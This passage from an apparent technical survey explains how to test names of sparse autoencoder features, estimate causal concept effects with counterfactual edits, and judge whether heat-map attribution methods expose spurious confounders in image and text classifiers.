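These criteria are strict because Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes, so a feature could fail even if it was correct on most texts. No feature passed, and the experiments didn't include one already known to be genuine, so it's hard to tell whether a genuine feature would pass.

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One passage, in which the writer planned how to answer a question about AI research, seems to have become a plain statement that generative AI is advancing quickly. The statement keeps the topic but drops the planning, so a planning feature should not respond to it. The directions to the temple count against the name "reasoning", but because they describe a plan, they don't clearly count against "planning".

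A cue can also be part of the process. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a reasoning model was to begin a new paragraph with "wait". The probability averaged 25.8% in solutions that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in those that ended in a right answer. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the word carries information about how the reasoning is going.

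In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder (a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once) to find the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Amplifying some of the features that raised it just made the model write "wait" over and over. Amplifying some of those that lowered it made the model start again from an earlier step or express uncertainty. These examples come from a single problem, but they show that a feature linked to a cue word can do more than produce the word.

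Finally, a concept may be spread over several features. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction by averaging activations from shortly before the model backtracked. Adding this direction made a reasoning model backtrack more, although it didn't directly promote words like "wait". But the direction was a poor detector of backtracking, because the model sometimes backtracked without it and sometimes didn't backtrack when it was present. They suspect that it is one of several directions that work together. A test that requires a single feature to track the whole concept would reject this direction, even though it affects backtracking.

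Ma and colleagues accept this limitation. Their results are good evidence against calling a feature "the reasoning feature" just because it ranks highly in a contrast, but they don't show that autoencoders contain nothing about reasoning.

### Features that respond without the cue

Later results from 2026 are mixed. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that written reasoning depends on a few strongly active features closely tied to syntax, which fits the results of Ma and colleagues. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different kind of autoencoder in *Beyond Token Scale*.

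An ordinary autoencoder encodes one token at a time, which encourages it to learn features for particular words. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an autoencoder, Mean-Chunk, on the averages. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they chose one feature per autoencoder and set its threshold so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it. They then had a language model rewrite 100 held-out passages of each kind twice, once with the reasoning but without the cue words, and once with cue words but without the reasoning.

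Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. This is evidence that a single feature can detect a kind of reasoning across different wordings.

However, the test favoured Mean-Chunk because the cue words came partly from the token-level features' strongest triggers, and the passages without reasoning were designed to keep those triggers. Mean-Chunk's feature may depend on other cues, which a search like Gemini's might have found.

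### A procedure for testing a name

**Researchers should decide what would refute a feature's name before they write any test texts.** This means setting what activation counts as a response and which error rates would be too high. The simplest prediction is that texts written to fit the name will activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that a public catalogue had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate it, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

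To test whether a feature responds to particular words rather than to the concept, researchers can insert its top words and phrases into texts that lack the concept. They can also write natural sentences with those words, such as a request to wait by a door. The share of these texts and sentences that activates the feature is the false-alarm rate. Inserting random words into another copy of the texts shows how much of the effect comes from the disruption.

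To test whether a feature responds to **the concept without the cue**, researchers can paraphrase texts that have the concept until the cue is gone. Someone who can't see the activations should confirm that the concept is still there. The miss rate is the share of paraphrases that fail to activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) estimates a similar rate by having a language model write new texts that resemble activating ones, but these may repeat the cue.

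A paraphrase aimed at a feature may barely affect it, so the rewrites need checking. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), rewrites aimed at a feature for introductory phrases changed its activation by only 9% (100% would be complete removal), but changed the other active features by 26% on average.

**Features can narrowly miss the cut-off.** An autoencoder that keeps only the K largest coefficients can drop a feature whose rank falls only slightly. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a paraphrase that moved a feature from 128th to 134th place, just past the cut-off. The auditor should also record the activation before the cut-off is applied.

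**Reporting both error rates** is better than averaging them, because an average can be misleading. Wang and colleagues averaged the detection rate on cue-free passages with the rejection rate on cue-only ones. A feature that never responds would score 50%, which is more than either token-level autoencoder scored (46.6% and 25.9%). The number of texts also matters, because finding no errors in 20 texts is still compatible with a true error rate of about 14%, and finding none in 100 texts with a rate of about 3%.

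When a language model judges whether a name fits a feature, the test items can contain cues that reveal the right answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found such a cue in stored tests for features of GPT-2, an early language model. In these tests, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the feature's name. The marks included the middle token in passages that activated the feature, but almost never did in the others, so a scorer could do well without reading the name. The language models rarely followed the cue in the few cases where it disagreed with the right answer. An auditor can still remove the cue by placing the marks in the same way in both groups.

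Together with the original texts and ordinary ones, the two sets of rewrites form a crossed design. The two error rates then suggest what to call the feature:

| | Few misses without the cue | Many misses without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Few false alarms** | The concept's name fits the texts tested | The feature may need both cue and concept, or cover only part of the concept |
| **Many false alarms** | The feature responds to either one, or to something broader | Name the feature after the cue |

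## What a change in the output shows and what it misses

A feature with an accurate name may still play no part in the model's decisions. The most direct check is to change the property in the input, run the model again and see whether the output changes. This test doesn't need access to the activations, so it is popular with outside auditors. It can miss features that the model uses and flag others that the model doesn't use.

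### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such a test tries to measure. For a concept C that is either present or absent, a classifier f and an image I, it is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over images. Here the intervention puts the concept into the picture or takes it out. A plain comparison of the pictures that happen to have the concept with those that don't would also pick up everything correlated with it.

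Suppose a classifier's logit, the score it converts into a probability, is 2a, where a is the feature from earlier and a positive logit means melanoma. The lens mark c doesn't affect this logit, so its causal concept effect is 0. But a and c agree in 90% of the photographs, so the average logit is 1.6 when c = +1 and −1.6 when c = −1, and the plain comparison gives 3.2.

If a program drew the pictures, it can redraw each one with only the concept changed, and the average difference in the network's output is the concept's exact effect. Goyal and colleagues did this with pictures of a single bar, which a network classified as horizontal or vertical. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so the true effect of colour was zero, but testing with concept vectors gave colour the maximum score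 of 1.0.

For ordinary photographs, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and draws an image from a code. Theirs also took the class and the concept as inputs, so they could draw two pictures from the same code, one with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's outputs. The table gives results for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in.

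| Task | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Generated pairs | Plain comparison | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The estimates from the generated pairs came close to the true effect. A variant redrew a real picture with the concept flipped. It measured only about half the effect in the 99% rows (0.30 and 0.35), perhaps because the code it extracted from the picture still contained the concept. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks tended to ignore the pasted object, even though it predicted the class.

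### How the test misses a feature

Many audits record only whether the label changes. Suppose the logit is 2a + c. The logit is 3 or 1 when a = +1, and −1 or −3 when a = −1, so flipping c does not change the label on any of the 1,000 photographs, but it always moves the logit by 2. For a suspicious lesion, flipping c from +1 to −1 lowers the predicted probability of melanoma from 95% to 73%, which would matter to a clinic that refers patients only above 90%. If hair covers the lesion and the classifier finds no pigment pattern either way (a = 0), the lens mark alone decides the label.

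Redundant copies can hide a feature even from someone who measures the logit. Suppose the lens darkens two corners of the photograph, c₁ and c₂, and the classifier computes 2a + max(c₁, c₂). When both corners are dark, brightening one (setting it to −1) changes nothing, because the maximum is still +1. Brightening both lowers the logit by 2. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and warns that researchers who change one thing at a time will systematically miss such causes.

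The direction of the edit also matters. Darkening one corner of a clean photograph raises the maximum from −1 to +1, so adding the mark reveals an effect that removing it didn't. Reber and colleagues recommend deciding whether to measure the effect on examples that have the attribute, on those that lack it, or on both, because the results can differ substantially.

**Opposite effects** can cancel. If one path through the network adds c to the logit and another subtracts it, the logit is 2a whatever c is. Blurred photographs might block the second path, and flipping c would then move the logit by 2. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker and makes the hiker duck. Ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a feature can affect a later part of a network, and that part can affect the output, without the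 feature itself affecting the output.

Effects can also cancel across examples. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, consider an output w₁w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. Flipping w₁ reverses the output every time, but half of the changes are +2 and half are −2, so the average effect is zero. An auditor who doesn't know w₂ would find no statistical relation between w₁ and the output at all. Gao and Zhao instead draw a new value of w₁ at random, keep w₂ and compare the new output Y′ with the original Y:

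share explained = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 Var(Y))

Here the share is 1, since w₁ matters in every case. Averaging the absolute changes would also have revealed the effect.

**Features that have no effect on the test data** may affect the output elsewhere. Suppose the logit is 2a + 3cg, where g is 1 for photographs taken with a flash and 0 otherwise. If no test photograph used a flash, flipping c changes no outputs. If a hospital uses the flash for 30% of its photographs, the lens mark determines the label on all of those photographs. The mark disagrees with the pigment on a tenth of them, so the classifier disagrees with the pigment on 3% of all photographs.

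Further training can have a similar effect. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on existing activations, the classifiers relied more on the easier of two features. A lens mark that one classifier does not use could therefore become important to the next one built on the same network.

Networks with similar loss and weight size can also respond differently to the same change in training. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and, at various points, tripled the weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights, for 200 steps. The differences in response were highly reproducible (a reliability of 0.93 after 500 steps). The task had no confounder, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about confounders.

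### Edits that change more than the concept

The opposite error occurs when the edit also changes something the model uses. Suppose the classifier computes 2a and ignores c, and an auditor trains an image editor on the confounded photographs. Because suspicious pigment and lens marks tend to occur together in those photographs, the editor flips a in the same direction as c in 80% of its edits. Each of these edits moves the logit by 4 and the others leave it unchanged, so the average shift is 3.2, even though the true effect of c is 0.

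This is the same number the plain comparison gave. The pigment is suspicious in 90% of photographs with the mark and 10% of those without, so an editor that reproduces this correlation has to change a in 80% of pairs. The auditor has measured the correlation again, with a method that takes more work.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their image generator could make this mistake, for example by drawing cars when told to add bicycles. They propose checking that editing the class itself has a large effect and that editing a random label unrelated to the picture has almost none. On coloured digits, editing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and editing the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the generator is faulty, but the faulty pigment editor could pass both because neither check involves a and c together.

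Rewriting each text twice, to change the concept and then change it back, as Reber and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem either, because a changes with c in both directions. They also compare the scores of the original texts with those of the twice-rewritten texts, which should match if only the concept changed. This comparison reveals changes that the second rewrite doesn't undo, such as corrected typos, but it would miss pigment that appears and disappears with the lens mark.

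A better check is to have a dermatologist or a separate classifier label *a* in the edited photographs, with no information about which edit was made. The auditor can then look at the 20% of edits that did not change the pigment, where the average shift is zero, and compare those photographs with the rest, since they may be unusual.

### Sensitivity to any edit at all

Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question, so when editing a concept in the question changes the answer, it is hard to attribute the change to that concept. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant.

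They argue that an edit to a text always changes at least the concept and the words that express it. An editor can also change a patient's gender in several ways, such as replacing the pronouns or stating the gender outright, and a model may respond differently to each. They therefore recommend testing whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than a paraphrase.

The paraphrase should change about as many tokens as the targeted edit. On a question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. A small gender edit would therefore look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase, and a large edit would look worse than it is compared with a light one.

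Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine a study that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style in 100 medical cases. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five involved adding expressive language to the texts given to the smaller model. Repeated answers to the unchanged question were too weak a control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the variation among those repeated answers, but 12 of the 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases.

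The procedure can detect large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But with only 100 cases, it could easily miss a moderate effect. A paraphrase may also slightly change the meaning of a medical text, which would make the baseline too high. The results therefore don't show that the models ignore gender.

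The number of changed answers also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Suppose a gender swap changes 15% of answers, always from "treat" to "don't treat", while a paraphrase changes 15%, half in each direction. Both edits have the same flip rate, but only the gender swap systematically denies patients treatment.

Yang and colleagues measured the direction of the output change on short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the gender from male to female reduced Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, cutting the odds by about 40%. The gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies and a shift of 0.5 rarely moved them across zero. Gender acts here like the lens mark in 2a + c, but with an even smaller weight.

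In simulations, measures that compared the full probabilities for each question detected moderate effects much better than the flip rate did. These measures require access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

### Benchmarks built from a known causal graph

Nobody can observe how someone would have written a text if a single fact had been different. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) describes two substitutes. People can edit the text to change one concept, or the auditor can look for another text that matches the original on every recorded concept except that one. CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, contains many human edits, and researchers have used them as the reference for judging other methods, although they are also approximations.

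Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human edits by creating the texts from causal graphs that they wrote themselves. Each graph has at least eight concepts, and an equation with a random noise term sets the value of each concept from its causes. They produce a pair of texts as follows:

1. Draw values for all the concepts, along with a persona for the writer and a template based on real texts.
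2. Have GPT-4o write the text from these, with randomness in its word choice turned off.
3. Set one concept to a new value, keep the noise, persona and template, and recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values.

The benchmark has 3,247 pairs in three datasets: interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence; posts to a medical forum, used to predict disease; and personal statements from job applicants, used to predict how qualified they are. Toker and colleagues ran five models on the pairs and used the change in each model's output as the reference effect. They then tested how well eight explanation methods estimated these effects.

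Error distance measures how far the estimates are from the reference, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method ranks the effects of two changes correctly, so 1 is perfect. The table shows averages for some of the methods.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a similar text, using predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
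| Find a similar text, using general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (disease posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method's lead was larger for DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same tasks, than for GPT-4o. For DeBERTa, the best method's error was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the method that used predicted concepts. For GPT-4o, the errors were 0.48 and 0.52.

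Edits by a language model ranked pairs of effects about as well as guessing, although on CEBaB they had done better than searching for similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that the edits did well on CEBaB because people wrote its reference texts by editing, which language models imitate well. If so, part of that success came from resembling human edits rather than from measuring the effect correctly.

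LIBERTy's reference effects are exact only for the process that generated the texts. Changing a concept's value in the prompt may also change GPT-4o's wording elsewhere, so a reference effect can include some of the general sensitivity that Yang and colleagues found. The graphs are also simplified guesses about the world.

The reference effects also include changes that follow from the intervention. In the data on job applicants, gender affects the applicant's rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender also changes these concepts, and the true effect on the rating is 0.369, measured by adding up the changes in all the class probabilities. Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned on this data, had a sensitivity of 0.361. It could have reached this value by responding only to education and experience. To test whether a model uses gender itself, an auditor has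 to change the gender while keeping the qualifications fixed.

Toker and colleagues also report that language models without fine-tuning were less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of how companies train them. This was true for most of the results, but in the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.724, higher than any fine-tuned model's and well above the true effect of 0.484.

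### Working from the predictions alone

Some features are hard to edit. There are many ways to make a mole more symmetrical, and doing so also changes its area and border. If the auditor has recorded the feature for each picture, statistical tests on the existing predictions may help.

In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler test whether a feature and the model's prediction are still related among pictures with the same true label. They reason that only the label could cause both, so any relation that remains must come from the model's use of the feature.

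One experiment used this test on noisy pictures of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns of pixels appeared in every box and in no cross, and the network had a single filter that could detect only one of them. All seven patterns predicted the network's output almost perfectly, with R² between 0.978 and 1. Within each class, only the random noise varied, and only the noise in the pattern that the network used affected the output. The test correctly identified that pattern and found no significant relation between the other six and the output.

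The researchers then tested a network that recognises everyday objects. An object's vertical position was relevant for 51 of 80 classes but its horizontal position for only 10, which makes sense because training included randomly mirrored pictures. In a skin classifier, the symmetry of the lesion was relevant to the score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but the test found no relation to the score for melanoma (p = 0.632). The high p-value doesn't prove that the model ignores symmetry when scoring melanoma, and the evidence for seborrheic keratosis is not very strong.

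A confounder other than the label can mislead this test. In the invented clinics, suppose the classifier recognises the specialist clinic by its lighting and ignores the lens mark. Of the 325 melanomas with a lens mark, 320 (98%) come from that clinic, compared with 80 of the 125 without a mark (64%). The predictions therefore differ between marked and unmarked melanomas, which makes it look as though the classifier uses the mark. Comparing only photographs from the same clinic would fix this if the records named the clinic.

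Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, allow for confounders that nobody recorded. They use an algorithm called FCI, short for fast causal inference, which tests many combinations of variables for conditional independence and works out which causal graphs fit the results. Its answer for each feature takes one of three main forms:

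- **feature → prediction** means that the feature causes the prediction.
- **feature ↔ prediction** means that a hidden factor affects both, and the feature isn't a cause.
- **feature ∘→ prediction** means that the feature may be a cause, but the data can't rule out a hidden factor.

The researchers tested this on simulated pictures of shapes, using a classifier that relied only on horizontal and vertical bars. Triangles were more common in pictures with a horizontal bar or a circle, so their presence was correlated with the prediction. The researchers left the horizontal bar out of the list of features to simulate a confounder that the auditor had missed. FCI correctly identified the vertical bar as a possible cause and ruled out the triangle.

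The circles were correlated with the triangles but not with the prediction. If triangles affected the prediction, circles would have been correlated with it too, so the correlation between triangles and the prediction must have come from something else. An auditor can use this reasoning only if the data contains a variable that plays the role of the circles.

The results on real data were less certain. Sani and colleagues trained a network on 240 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia, and ran FCI on 100 resampled versions of the data. FCI most consistently labeled fluid around the lung, collapsed lung tissue and infiltration as causes or possible causes of the prediction, which is medically plausible. However, they had chosen healthy X-rays with no findings, so every finding occurred only in pneumonia cases and would have correlated with an accurate prediction whether or not the network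 used it.

FCI also assumes that variables are independent only when no causal path connects them. Effects that cancel violate this assumption. In Gao and Zhao's example, FCI would find no link between w₁ and the output, even though w₁ reverses the output every time.

### Choosing what else to measure

An output test is enough when the edit is clean and the output changes in a way that matters. Comparing outputs for photographs of the same moles with and without surgical ink showed that the ink caused false alarms, and this did not require examining the network's internals. A negative result can also answer a narrow question, such as whether removing all traces of the lens would change any diagnosis at one clinic this month. It is much weaker evidence about a model that the clinic plans to retrain or use elsewhere.

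Recording the logit or the probabilities takes almost no extra work if the auditor has access to them, and it would reveal the lens mark's effect on 2a + c for the first photograph. Accuracy can miss even large effects. In Truong's experiment, 61% of the networks were below 1% accuracy and 14% were above 99% when the effect was measured, so most pairs would have shown no difference in accuracy. Truong compared test losses instead.

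Changing the test set can reveal features that the logit doesn't. An auditor could cover the lesions to see whether the lens mark decides the label on its own, and include photographs from other clinics, cameras and lighting conditions. The auditor should also remove marks that usually occur together, both individually and as a group, starting with those that the same equipment produces.

Probing the internal layers can help narrow the search. If a probe shows that the lens mark is encoded twice, the auditor knows to change both copies. If the mark is still encoded near the output, the auditor has more reason to doubt a negative result. The auditor can then test the separate paths by editing activations.

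The test can also measure changes in an internal feature instead of the output. Mueller studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. Earlier work had kept only the features that changed the model's answer, and found one that promoted the next number but had no apparent source. Mueller instead measured what changed that feature, and found that features for individual numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences.

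The same search also found features for citations in square brackets, possibly only because the test texts contained many citations. Looking at every internal effect therefore finds causes that an output test misses, but it can also return far more features than the auditor needs to explain the answer. Mueller recommends using more varied texts and checking the explanation on a separate dataset that differs in controlled ways.

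## Whether heat maps and similar explanations reveal a confounder

An auditor who edits the input has to decide beforehand what to edit. Feature attribution instead scores every pixel by its contribution to the output. The auditor views the scores as a heat map, hoping it will highlight an unexpected confounder.

The best-known example of heat maps revealing a confounder comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Its heat maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's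 output from "car" to "horse".

### How the scores are calculated

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some then multiply this by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a reference image, usually black. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse example, works backwards from the output. It divides each neuron's score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels, whose scores add up to the output.

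Perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.

The classifier from earlier computes the logit 2a + c, which is 3 for a photograph where a and c are both +1. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives a score of 2 for a and 1 for c, which add up to the logit. Perturbation also gives c a score of 1, because setting c to 0 lowers the logit by 1. If the classifier computed 2a instead, the score for c would be 0. These scores are correct because the classifier is linear and receives a and c directly. A real network receives pixels and combines them in much more complicated ways.

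### Early tests with planted artefacts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a confounder to someone who didn't know about it. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of training images. A model counted as reliant on the signal if adding it to images the model had placed in other classes moved over 85% of them into the signal's class. A model counted as normal if this figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

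They then compared heat maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. The table shows the results of two gradient methods for the tag on hand X-rays. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
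| Reliant and normal models on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The second row makes the first less encouraging, because the tag also stood out in maps of a model that didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the ideal better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71).

The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Guided backpropagation gave very similar maps for the two models. The plain gradient's maps differed more, but a difference on an untagged image doesn't indicate a tag. For the blurred background, the heat maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

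Testing with concept vectors detected the tag and the stripes when they were among the concepts tested, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but had difficulty detecting the blur. When the signal wasn't among the concepts tested, the scores for the other concepts didn't reveal the problem. Adebayo and colleagues also ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. For all three signals, more images containing the signal appeared near the top when the model relied on it, but this method required someone to choose a test image that contained the signal.

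They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for models that relied on a spurious signal was 4. With heat maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. It fell to 2 only for participants who had both the warning and the concept scores. With training-point rankings the median was also 3, but participants who saw them rated normal models 3 as well.

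Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reported more positive results in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. They compared six techniques by the share of the artefact's pixels that scored in the top 10%, and by how much the map changed when they added the artefact.

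The best methods overall were SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier that produces its own maps as part of each prediction. SHAP was very good at finding the tag, which is small enough to fit inside the patches that SHAP hides, but had trouble finding the lines. Guided backpropagation highlighted the artefact about equally whether or not it had been in the training data.

The test somewhat favoured the methods, because Sun and colleagues used only images whose predicted class changed when they added the artefact. An auditor can select such images only after finding the artefact. The selection also makes the 0% condition hard to interpret. The network had never seen the artefact in training, but the artefact still changed its predictions on these images, so an accurate map could reasonably highlight it.

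### A watermark that stands out whether or not it matters

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether heat maps reflect what a model has learned. It uses three training sets made from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half the dogs and half the cats had one, and in the third set none did.

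The networks trained on the confounded set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

The researchers then ran five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, on test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether a network's training set was confounded or balanced explained only 2–3%.

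An edge detector, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and uses no trained model, produced similar maps. Treating each pixel's brightness as its importance also gave the watermark a high score.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. In the confounded training set, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on it had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar data and 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness an importance that depended mainly on the brightness of the test picture, regardless of the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in altered pictures only when the training data were confounded.

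Clark and colleagues used only convolutional networks and default settings, and ignored the sign of the scores. Signed scores might distinguish the networks better, since a watermark that counts towards "dog" should have a consistent sign. The watermark was also an imperfect clue, so the confounded networks still relied partly on the animals. Even so, an auditor looking at any of these maps would have seen a bright watermark.

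### Why the maps fail

Many attribution scores depend on the numbers used to represent a pixel. Suppose 0 is black and 1 is white, a watermark pixel has a value of 0.9, a typical pixel has a value of 0.5, and the model adds the two values. Multiplying gradient by value gives the watermark pixel a score of 0.9 and the typical pixel a score of 0.5. If we reverse the encoding so that 0 is white, and rewrite the model to subtract both values from 2, the picture and the output stay the same. But the scores become −0.1 and −0.5, so the watermark pixel is now the less important of the two by magnitude.

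Clark and colleagues saw this effect when they retrained their networks with reversed encoding. Two of the five methods now assigned the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. Two others still assigned it more, probably because they respond to sharp edges, which reversing the encoding doesn't remove.

A watermark can also receive a high score for a legitimate reason. A network trained on balanced data may need to detect the watermark to subtract its effect from the image of the animal underneath, just as the second sensor is used to cancel the heartbeat. Removing this ability could make the network worse.

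A heat map can outline a tag, but confounders such as a colour cast, scanner noise or a slight blur may affect every pixel and so have no specific location to highlight. If a classifier recognises a hospital by its staining, the map may highlight the tumour cells because they are stained too, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence that the classifier examines the tumour.

Even when a heat map highlights the right place, it doesn't show which property of that place matters. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, put a watermark on every portrait in a set of smiling and unsmiling faces, but usually made it bolder on the smiling ones. The heat maps highlighted the watermark, but the network was responding to its opacity. An auditor who counted watermarks would have found no difference between the two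 classes. Likewise, if a heat map highlights the lesion in a skin photograph, the network could be responding to the lesion's pigment, its size or the lighting.

### When attribution has found artefacts

A few clean heat maps can't rule out a confounder that appears in only some of the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps for a whole dataset into groups:

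1. Compute a heat map for every image in a class and shrink the maps to reduce noise.
2. Link each map to the ones most similar to it.
3. Use the eigenvectors of this network of links to place similar maps close together, and divide them into groups.
4. Have a person look at each group and work out what its maps have in common.

For the horse classifier, this produced four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags on upright pictures; and tags on wide ones. It also revealed that a neural network trained on the same collection recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make their pictures square, which usually continued a plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

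Grouping heat maps doesn't remove the effect of salience, because if the maps highlight tags regardless of what the model uses, the tagged pictures will still form a group. The horse result is convincing because the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider in pictures where the other classifier's maps highlighted the tag, and because cutting out the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

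The method also needs enough examples of each pattern and someone who can recognise the pattern. Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly when features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation. They recommend computing the maps at a deeper layer when features overlap in the image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that comparing classes by hand becomes impractical when there are many.

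**Comparing several models** can reduce the effect of salience. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compared the network being audited with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected confounder. They divided the images into regions, ranked the regions by importance for each network, and took each region's median rank over the test images. They then correlated the audited network's ranking with the confounder network's, controlling for the balanced network's ranking. All three networks see the same images, so this should remove much of the importance that comes from the images themselves.

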